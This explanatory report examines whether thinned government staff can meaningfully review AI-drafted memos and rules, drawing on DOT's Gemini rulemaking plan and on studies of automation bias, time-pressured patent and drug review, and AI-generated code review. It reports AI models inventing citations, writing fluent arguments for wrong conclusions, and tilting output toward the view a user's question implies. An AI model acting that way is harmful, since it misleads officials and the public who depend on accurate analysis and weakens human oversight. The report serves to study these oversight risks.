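# Can a reduced government staff meaningfully review AI-drafted analysis?

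## What is a reviewer of an AI-drafted government memo supposed to check?

Before an agency head makes an important decision, a civil servant usually describes the problem, the evidence and the options in writing, and recommends one option. The document may be a two-page briefing or a long report. In the United States it may also be a proposed rule, which is the published text of a regulation an agency wants to make, together with its reasons. Officials have recently begun using large language models to write these documents. A large language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. "AI-drafted analysis" means a memo, report, proposed rule or briefing whose text and reasoning came mostly from such a model.

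The usual safeguard for an AI-drafted memo is a person who reads it before it goes any further, and how much protection this gives depends on what that person does. Review means examination by someone with the time, knowledge and authority to change or reject the draft. Rubber-stamping is approval without an examination that could have changed the result. Both end in a signature, so they look the same from the outside.

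ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to have Gemini write federal transportation rules, which cover such things as aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that getting a draft rule from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. Government Executive (2025), a trade publication for federal managers, reported that making or undoing a rule typically takes a year, though that includes the White House review and public comment, which come after Zerzan's 30 days.

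One attendee at a December 2025 demonstration recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. The word "proofread", now associated with the plan, also comes from an employee, who was describing the job the presenter seemed to have in mind for staff. Zerzan's own standard, recorded in the notes, was "We want good enough."

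Federal data cited by ProPublica show that DOT had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, about 7 percent, after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The losses included more than 100 attorneys, but the overall percentage doesn't show how many of the other lost staff wrote or checked rules. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), by Jordan Ascher, policy counsel at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, describes an administration that is cutting the wider federal workforce while pursuing an ambitious programme of repeals, and turning to AI to close the gap.

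### How a memo or a rule normally gets made

For an ordinary memo, an analyst writes a draft, colleagues who know the subject comment, a lawyer reviews anything with legal consequences, and one or more senior officials clear it, meaning they formally approve it. The number of people involved depends on the office and the stakes.

More people handle a rule, and DOT's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), which took effect on 27 May, lists them. The part of the department that wants the rule (the Federal Aviation Administration, say) first files a request stating why the rule is necessary, what law permits it and roughly what it will cost. If a working group and then a leadership council agree, staff draft the text. A quality officer checks the draft for plain language, technical soundness and general quality, and the chief counsel's office checks it for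 legal support. The Secretary's policy, public affairs, budget, governmental affairs and general counsel offices then have 7 calendar days to comment or agree. The drafters have 14 days to deal with the comments.

After that, the general counsel asks the Secretary to approve the package. A "significant" rule then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations. Broadly, a rule is significant if it has an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more or raises novel legal or policy issues. Once the department publishes the proposal, the public normally gets at least 30 days to comment, and typically 60 for a significant rule. Staff must consider every timely comment before they finish the rule.

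If "ready for White House review" in Zerzan's 30-day target means what it means in the procedures, the Secretary's offices and the replies to their comments can take 21 of those days. That leaves nine for the request, the draft, the quality officer and the lawyers. Gemini shortens the drafting, which is only one of those steps, and the time it saves does not automatically go to reviewers.

### What drops out when a model writes the draft

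An AI-drafted memo still goes through the quality officer, the lawyers and the Secretary's five offices. But they all read a text that someone else has already worked on, and in a traditional draft much of the checking happened earlier, while the analyst was writing. She might open the accident data to get a number and see that the series broke in 2015, call an engineer, or change the proposal after finding that she couldn't show the benefits exceeded the costs. Nobody called this review, and no procedure lists it. "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," says Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University and former federal regulatory official, whom Ascher quotes.

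A lawyer who doubted a figure in an analyst's memo could also ask the analyst where it came from. If a model drafted the memo, the official who typed the prompt may know no more about the figure than the lawyer does.

Ascher argues that these worries are old. Senior officials have always delegated to fallible juniors and managed the risk by giving proper instructions and reading the results attentively, so a model can be treated like a law clerk or a research assistant. The comparison is partly right, since managers who never checked their juniors' footnotes were a problem before 2022. But it has weaknesses, some of which Ascher acknowledges. He notes that a model lacks a human worker's subjective judgement, grasp of context and professional accountability, and that how plausible its text sounds is only loosely related to how accurate it is. The last point may matter most to a reviewer, because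 experienced officials learn to treat clumsy prose as a warning that the writer didn't understand the subject, and a model's prose is rarely clumsy.

### Four jobs, none of them proofreading

A proposed rule on truck brakes might contain a sentence like this invented one: "A 2019 study found that monthly inspection cut brake failures by 30 percent; the Department therefore proposes to require monthly inspection." A proofreader would pass it, but a reviewer has four separate things to check.

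**Are the facts and sources real?** Someone has to find the cited study and open it, because models sometimes invent citations, and a real study may not contain the 30 percent figure the memo attributes to it. This is the most clerical part of the review, and a careful junior employee with library access can do much of it.

**Does the reasoning hold?** Suppose that the study exists, the number is right, and the researchers compared monthly inspection with no inspection at all. The study then doesn't show whether monthly is better than quarterly, so the memo's conclusion doesn't follow even though every fact is true. Faulty reasoning also leaves a rule vulnerable in court. Lauren McFerran, head of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade-union body, told a July 2026 panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that judges look for a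 "rational and supportable connection" between the evidence, the reasoning and the decision. Models don't help an agency much here because, as Ascher notes, they readily produce weak but presentable arguments for whatever position the user asks them to support.

**Is anything important missing or slanted?** The memo may omit a later study that found no effect, or the fact that small hauliers have no mechanic within a day's drive, and nothing on the page would reveal the omission. DOT's procedures require a significant proposal to discuss the alternatives and the reasons for not choosing them, so any reader can check that the discussion is there. Noticing that it omits the only worthwhile alternative requires knowledge of brakes. The prompt can also introduce slant. Ascher warns that model output tends to follow the view a user's question implies, so he wants reviewers to see the prompts.

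**Does the text meet the law?** A statute has to authorise the inspections. The department has to put the material it relied on in a public file, set out the effect on small businesses where the law requires that, and show that the expected benefits outweigh the costs. It also has to state the terms of the rule. When the presenter in December typed in a topic from the audience, Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking but, as one staffer recalled, appeared to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the actual rule. A live demonstration on a few keywords is weak evidence about what Gemini can do with proper instructions, but it illustrates how a draft can read well and still omit the rule.

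Proofreading only requires comparing the draft's words with the conventions of spelling, grammar and house style, but the four jobs mostly require material outside the draft: the cited study, the evidence the draft ignores, and the statute. Checking the reasoning is a partial exception, since a sharp reader can sometimes see a bad inference from the text alone, but she would have missed the gap between monthly and quarterly inspection unless she had opened the study.

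### When checking costs as much as doing

Some checks take much more effort than others. Ascher proposes that agencies not use a model's output when verifying it takes about as much effort as doing the analysis, or more. In his example, a lawyer can reasonably check that a rule fits the holding of one case, but checking a model's conclusion that the rule is consistent with all relevant precedent is much harder, because the lawyer must look for cases the model didn't mention.

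Public comments raise the same difficulty at scale. A proposed rule may draw thousands of significant comments, and the agency must answer them adequately or a court can strike the rule down. Agencies already commonly use AI to sort comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, a digest of an August 2026 news report, lists the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention among those using generative AI to do so. Reviewers can be sure that a summary has missed nothing only by reading the comments, which is the work the model was meant to save. Ascher suggests less laborious tests, such as running the model on an old rulemaking and comparing its summary with the one staff wrote at the time. That would measure the tool's typical quality but would not show whether it had missed a decisive comment on the current rule.

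The claim that a model does 80 to 90 percent of the work may be true of the typing. But if finding what a draft leaves out takes nearly as much work as the original analysis, staff are left with much more than the remaining 10 or 20 percent. Ascher concludes that an agency should generate no more text than people can check.

### Words for the ways a reviewer fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking and judgement. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts something wrong in the output, such as the 30 percent figure that isn't in the study. In an error of omission, she misses something because the machine left it out, such as the later study or the small hauliers. Checking every sentence in the draft helps her catch the wrong figure but does very little to help her notice that the small hauliers are missing.

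The catch rate is the share of serious errors in a draft that a reviewer finds. If a draft has ten and she finds six, the rate is 60 percent, and the four she misses are the residual error. In live work, an office can count the errors its reviewers caught but not the ones they missed, so it can't calculate the rate. If a reviewer reports no problems, the draft may have been clean or she may have read it badly. One way to estimate the rate is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a draft and count how many the reviewer finds. A single rate can also mislead, because a reviewer might find every fake citation but miss every alternative the draft left out.

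### The DOT plan since January

Two months before the demonstration, the department acknowledged in its *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) that it lacked some of the technical capabilities it needed to use AI at scale, which was a reason for caution. ProPublica also reported that staff had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which the department had not yet published.

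The clearest public development since then is a general AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), dated 26 August 2026. It does not mention Gemini or the 30-day target. When staff use AI for "a final DOT action document", a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. If those words have their ordinary meaning, this requires more than proofreading. But the policy's appendix, which defines twenty terms, does not define "reviewed", "validated" or "qualified". It also does not define "final DOT action document", so it is unclear whether the duty covers a proposed rule, the kind of document Gemini imitated in December. The posted copy also has a placeholder for its effective date, "JULY XX, 2026".

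One provision makes review harder. The department automatically deletes prompts and outputs after 7 days unless someone has filed them as official records. A draft can easily spend a week with the quality officer and the lawyers before it reaches the Secretary's offices, and by then the prompts that Ascher wants reviewers to see may have been deleted.

Other agencies are also using AI. The housing department and the consumer finance bureau, for instance, have used a deregulation tool called SweetREX, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation. Outsiders cannot find out how many published rules began as an AI draft. Dooling, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), writes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that the text can pass undetected. Anyone who wants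 to challenge a rule on the ground that nobody properly checked the AI draft must first find out that AI was used to write it.

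## What happens to professionals' judgement when the AI is wrong?

The Department of Transportation's policy depends on a "qualified and responsible employee" noticing when an AI draft is wrong. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments testing capable people's ability to do this. They gave management consultants, physicians and members of the public a model whose answer was wrong, left them free to ignore it, and compared their work with that of people who had no AI or a model that answered correctly.

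### The consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which hires about 1 percent of its applicants. The study used GPT-4, the most capable model available in June 2023. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it well.

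About half of the consultants developed and marketed a new shoe, a task GPT-4 had done well in pretests. The other 373 got a business case that the researchers and BCG had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to tell the chief executive of an invented company which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the conclusion. Even when given the instructions, the data and the interviews, GPT-4 would typically recommend the wrong brand.

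| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Graders' coherence score (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 took 18 percent less time than those without it, and those who had also seen the overview took 30 percent less. The consultants had good reasons to be careful, because the bottom 5 percent of performers lost a credit towards their annual bonus, supervisors heard about the top 20 percent, and BCG's appraisals don't reward finishing early.

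The 19% loss reported in the paper's abstract is a difference of 19 percentage points. Without AI, 84.5 percent of recommendations were correct, compared with roughly 65 percent for the two AI groups together. That is a relative fall of about 23 percent, and the share of wrong recommendations more than doubled, from 15.5 to about 35 percent.

The prompting overview seems to have made things worse when GPT-4 was wrong, which matters to any agency that plans to train its staff in prompting. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that GPT-4 itself did harm. If the overview made no difference, a gap at least this large between the two AI groups would still turn up by chance 8% to 10% of the time, depending on which background factors the analysis includes. On the shoe tasks, where GPT-4 was reliable, the overview improved people's work slightly.

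Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what an AI does well and what it does badly a "jagged frontier". Tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. The consultants couldn't tell from the difficulty of the brand case that they had crossed it. A policy memo probably crosses it several times, for instance when a model summarises an accident report accurately and then misjudges which hauliers a rule would affect.

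The result comes from a single case, chosen because GPT-4 failed on it, and the participants were early in their careers. Those with a year or less at the firm were about 12 points less likely to be right. The 19 points therefore measure what happens when a model is wrong in a plausible way, not how often an agency should expect that to happen.

### What the next reader sees

The last row of the table matters most for review. The graders were BCG consultants who had not taken part in the experiment and business students with grading experience. They scored how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was without knowing which brand was correct, so they were in roughly the same position as a senior official who receives a memo without its sources.

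AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Wrong recommendations written without AI averaged 5.3. Adding the researchers' estimates of the AI's effect gives about 7.1 for wrong recommendations written with GPT-4, and 6.8 for those whose writers had also seen the overview. Both are higher than the average for correct recommendations written without AI, which was just under 6.

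Without AI, right answers scored about 0.6 higher than wrong ones for quality of argument, so quality was a weak clue to correctness. With GPT-4 alone, that clue seems to have disappeared, because the same calculation gives right answers a score of about 6.7. These comparisons are rough. Only about 20 people in the group without AI got the case wrong, so the apparent advantage of wrong answers over right ones could easily be chance. The graders also weren't looking for errors, and some might have found the mistake if someone had given them the spreadsheet and asked them to check. But an official who decides which memos to examine closely by how well they read would have let these wrong answers through.

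### Physicians and planted errors

GPT-4 made its own mistake in the brand case, but researchers planted the mistakes in a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial. The physicians should have been hard to fool, because all had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

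Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then marked the answers, giving credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

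The physicians whose recommendations had no planted errors scored 84.9 percent on average, and those whose recommendations had them scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 percent of the time in the group without planted errors and 76.1 percent in the group with them. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

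These averages cover all six cases, but the recommendations differed in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows how much worse the physicians did with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better alone. A simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals also measured unaided performance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support pushed their accuracy well below what they managed unaided. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained group, so the 20 hours of training may have helped, but they didn't prevent a large loss.

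### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a defined part of the work to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking about the problem. They also consider it broader than automation bias, which they treat as a matter of particular errors.

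The experiments used short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents first, but the answer is 5 cents. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short justification.

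People working alone answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. Those with access to the AI answered 71.0 percent correctly when the AI was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time.

That last figure overstates how often the AI changed anyone's mind, because more than half of the answers were wrong without AI and the faulty advice matched the mistake people already tend to make. The drop in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure. If faulty advice did harm only when people opened the chat, the drop on those questions was about 27 points. The AI would then have turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly a quarter of the cases where people consulted it and it was wrong, which is still a large effect.

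People using the AI also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0 percent against 65.3 percent for people working alone, and those who received more faulty answers were not significantly less confident. Across all questions, whether the AI's answer was correct or faulty, the AI raised accuracy by only about 5 points. If AI drafts make reviewers more confident, an office can't rely on reviewers' doubts to identify faulty drafts.

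In one further experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question reduced accuracy with and without the AI, but did not reliably change how well people told good advice from bad. In another, paying people for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether they were right improved their judgement of the advice. They rejected faulty advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for people who got neither, and followed correct advice slightly more often. They still accepted more than half of the faulty advice they had asked for. Government would find the feedback hard to copy because an official who clears a memo may not learn for years, if ever, whether it was right.

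The participants were members of the public and people recruited through a university laboratory, and the puzzles took a minute or two, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how a lawyer would perform when reading a proposed rule. These experiments are most useful because they include a comparison group without AI and show that people remain vulnerable to AI errors when they are paid to be right.

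### Why people accept a wrong answer

Research on automation bias began with pilots and cockpit systems, long before language models. Part of the bias comes from the effort of checking, which seems less necessary once a finished answer is available. If this is right, people should defer more when an answer is harder to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do. Reviewers of a memo would then defer most on questions they can't answer from the draft alone, such as whether it has ignored a relevant study.

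Another part is that people carry trust over from one task to the next. A consultant who has watched GPT-4 produce a good marketing plan has a reason to believe its analysis of a spreadsheet. That inference would often be sound with a human colleague, but it is a poor guide to a model because the frontier is jagged, meaning that a model can do well on one task and fail at another that seems equally hard. Good performance on neighbouring tasks makes the bad answer believable, so a model that is usually right would be more dangerous to a reviewer than one that is wrong everywhere.

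*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The AI in that study was almost always wrong by design, so the effect may differ with a reliable one. The researchers couldn't tell whether participants trusted the AI, found it easier to commit when an answer was available, or missed their own doubts because the text was fluent. For a reviewer, "I can't tell whether this estimate is right" is often the correct finding, and a confident estimate in the draft may make her less likely to report it.

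Fluency is the explanation most specific to language models, but it has less direct evidence than one might expect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident prose makes automation bias worse, but notes that none of the studies it covered tested this directly. The consultants' coherence scores show that a model can make a wrong argument read well, but not that the consultants accepted GPT-4's answer for that reason.

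Asking a model to explain its recommendations does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong ones, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An AI-drafted memo always comes with an explanation, because a memo consists mostly of reasons.

### The gains, and what happens on average

The other half of the consultant experiment supports using these models anyway. On its 18 shoe tasks, which ranged from dividing up the market to writing a press release, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced answers that graders scored about 32 percent higher. Both the weaker and stronger halves of the consultants improved, the weaker half more. The advantage was slightly larger when three people with training in footwear design regraded the answers. An analyst with 20 memos due would lose a lot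 of speed and quality by refusing the tool.

Shaw and Nave found that correct advice raised accuracy by 25 points and faulty advice lowered it by 14. By a rough calculation, if people kept using the AI in the same way, it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. Current models would easily exceed that on most office work. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and one wrong estimate that decides a rule matters more to an agency than ten slightly better paragraphs elsewhere.

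Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises their results, gives the gain as 0.64 and the shortfall as 0.23 in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. On this scale, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

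The result depended mostly on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. If that pattern holds for memos, a reviewer who is more reliable on the subject than the model improves a draft, while a less reliable reviewer may do harm by overruling things the model got right.

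*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by Vaccaro and colleagues of their 2024 analysis, doesn't support the hope that newer systems would close the gap between people working with AI and the better of the two working alone. It puts the advantage of people with AI over people alone at 0.53, from 1,955 measurements, and their shortfall against the better of the two at 0.35, from 171. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the uncertainty around the new figure includes the old one. There had been some reason for the hope, because the 2024 analysis found no overall loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes. More than 90 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular task. The 2024 analysis found losses in decision tasks, which would include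 deciding whether to approve a memo, and gains in content creation, which would include writing one.

People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring an AI that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians GPT-4 and others only their usual resources. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians would have done much better by copying GPT-4's answers, whereas the consultants with the brand case would have done much better by ignoring them. Reviewers therefore need to be able to tell which answers are wrong, because telling them to trust the AI less would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

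### From doing a task to reviewing a draft

These people were consulting an AI to solve a problem, not reviewing a colleague's draft, so they are most like the official who prompts Gemini and edits the output. The evidence therefore applies fairly directly to her. She is probably less reliable than she would be writing the memo without AI whenever the model makes a plausible mistake, and she is likely to be more confident.

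The implications are less clear for the lawyer or budget officer who reads the memo later. She might be more sceptical than the consultants were, because she didn't choose the model's answer, has no stake in it, and is expected to find fault. But the consultants missed the decisive facts even with the spreadsheet and interview notes in front of them, and a later reader often has only the memo.

A radiology study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is closer to the task of reviewing AI-drafted analysis. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms that each came with a suggested rating, so they could check the suggestion against the evidence. They gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but between 20 and 46 percent of the time, depending on their experience, when it was wrong. The AI was simulated, and rating a mammogram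 is different from reviewing a 40-page rule. Still, the study suggests that having the evidence available doesn't protect reviewers from error if they see the AI's conclusion first.

The models in these experiments are old. A current model might well read the interview notes correctly and recommend the right brand, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. Newer models affect how often a reviewer meets a wrong answer more than how she responds to one, because the researchers supplied the wrong answers that the physicians and puzzle-solvers saw, and those answers didn't depend on any weakness in GPT-4o. Researchers have since used the same method with ChatGPT-5.1, planting errors in three of six cases for 72 physicians. But *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy,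 and both groups saw the errors, so it can't show how much the errors harmed the physicians' judgement.

Newer models are still uneven in what they do well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. If a reviewer learned in 2023 where GPT-4 tended to go wrong, her knowledge is now out of date, and she has to keep updating it as her agency changes models.

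The experimental conditions differ from an agency's in two more ways. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that their results apply best where employers put quality within the allotted time ahead of speed, and that the effects may differ substantially where speed itself is rewarded. An office trying to draft rules in 30 days is closer to the second case. The experimenters also made the AI wrong on half of the physicians' cases and about half of the puzzles, far more often than a useful tool would be. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious than an official gets from reviewing 50 sound drafts in a row.

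## Do people check less when there is more to review and the drafts are usually right?

An official who has 50 mostly sound drafts to clear is short of time for each one. More colleagues would solve that, but people who rarely find a fault would still tend to look less carefully for the next one.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent Office gives its examiners a set number of hours for each application, based on how complex the technology is and on the examiner's grade in the General Schedule, the federal pay scale. Each promotion cuts the hours by 10 to 15 percent. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For one in compound tools, among the simplest fields, an examiner gets 19.7 hours at GS-7 and 10.2 at GS-14.

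The patent office presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner has to grant the patent unless they set out a reason to reject it. A memo in clearance similarly tends to go forward unless someone objects, and in both cases objecting takes more work than agreeing.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), Frakes and Wasserman used records of 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners as they were promoted. Grant rates rose with every promotion. By the simplest estimate, an examiner granted 19 percentage points more of her applications at GS-14 than at GS-7. Estimates with stricter controls range from about 9 to 14 points. Examiners granted 68 percent of applications overall, and Frakes and Wasserman calculate that this would fall by about 14 points if everyone had as many hours per application as a GS-7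 examiner.

Promotion brings other changes, so the pattern alone wouldn't prove that time was the cause. But Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with herself, to account for lenient people being promoted or staying longer. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so senior examiners don't get the easy ones. The researchers also checked whether promotion predicted that the applicant was a large organisation, which an examiner can't influence. From GS-12 upwards it didn't, though the share of large applicants rose slightly with promotion in the lower grades.

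Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down while the examiner stayed in the same grade. Examiners with nine or more years at GS-14 had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. This pattern looks more like people adjusting to a sudden loss of time than growing more lenient with experience, which is the most serious rival explanation. Reduced supervision could also explain the jumps, because examiners at the top grades gain the authority to sign off their own work. Grant rates rose at the lower promotions too, which bring no formal change in supervision, but supervisors may relax informally.

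Examiners cut back on searching, which matters as much as the extra grants. To reject an application as obvious, an examiner usually has to search for earlier inventions and combine several of them, which takes longer than other kinds of rejection. Between GS-7 and GS-14, obviousness fell by about 4 percentage points as a share of rejections, from an average of 45 percent. Examiners also found a smaller share of the earlier work that their patents cited. They didn't cut back on rejecting inventions as useless or outside patent law, which requires no search. A memo reviewer under the same pressure would probably keep checking what she can judge from the page and stop looking for studies that the draft omits.

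The study measures how many patents examiners granted, so the extra grants are errors only if examiners would have decided correctly with more time, as Frakes and Wasserman assume. Renewals give this assumption some support, because owners were about 22 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if the examiner had granted it at GS-14 rather than at GS-7. But later patents didn't cite the GS-14 patents significantly less. The study is strong evidence that examiners approve more when they have less time, and weaker evidence that the extra approvals were errors.

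### Approvals at the deadline

A 1992 law led the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to work to deadlines when deciding on new drugs. Since a 1997 revision, the standard deadline has been 10 months, or six for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined approval times for new drugs the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004 and found that many approvals came just before the deadline.

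In Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), Carpenter says that drugs approved just before the deadline were two to three times more likely to leave the market over safety concerns. They were also two to seven times more likely to receive a "black box" revision, an added warning on the label.

The drug finding is evidence of actual harm, which the patent study lacks, but it is weaker evidence of cause. Approval dates were not randomly assigned, and a drug that keeps reviewers busy until the last week may be riskier whatever the date. The FDA disputed the finding and prepared a rebuttal, as Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported at the time.

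An agency could look for the same bunching in its own records. If nearly all of the Secretary's offices at the Department of Transportation agree to draft rules on the seventh and last day allowed, they may be ending their examination because of the deadline.

### Twice the code and the same few comments

The patent and drug studies did not involve AI, but software companies have already used AI to raise output faster than they can review it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before the company accepts, or merges, it. It is the closest software equivalent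 of a draft memo awaiting clearance.

The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company's own labels attributed about 90 percent of them to AI. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

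| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Throughout the period, the median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for substantive review, and the extra volume mostly got a silent approval or no human review at all. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so the figures for written comments may understate how much people checked. Some of the decline in human review was also the company's choice, because late in the period it began routing some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

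Reviewers elsewhere have cut back too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing comments on changes made with AI at 36 percent of the early 2024 rate per thousand lines. For changes with no trace of AI, the figure was 46 percent. The large fall on both kinds suggests that reviewers were short of time for everything, and not just too trusting of AI, although some of the apparently human changes may contain undetected AI code.

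Comparisons within the same period also give little sign that reviewers check AI work less closely. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments on the work of four out of five AI agents than on human work. The exception is *On Autopilot?* (2026), which found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

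### What a flat revert rate can hide

Engineers can revert, or undo, a merged change that turns out to be faulty. If thinner review had let many more faults through at the company He and colleagues studied, reverts should have become more common. Instead, reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, and the share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly level.

The researchers also found that in the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the extra fixes seem to reflect more activity in general rather than more need for repairs.

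One reassuring possibility is that the AI's code was good and the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. The human comments may also have prevented few faults in the first place.

But a revert requires someone to notice the fault. If the share of changes with a fault doubled and the share of faults that people notice halved, the revert rate would stay the same. This is plausible because noticing faults after a merge also takes attention, which the company was short of. He and colleagues acknowledge that merge and revert rates don't measure defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out some harm.

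An agency has even less reason than a software company to be reassured by a low number of corrections. Bad code often crashes or annoys a customer within days, but a rule that overstates the benefits of monthly brake inspections causes no such obvious problem. The closest equivalent of reverting code is withdrawing a document or losing in court, which usually happens only if an outsider looks for the error.

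### When there is usually nothing to find

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who had to notice the failures of an automated system. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Lapses, which the researchers called automation-induced "complacency", occurred when people had other tasks to do at the same time. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports that both experts and novices have these lapses and that simple practice doesn't prevent them.

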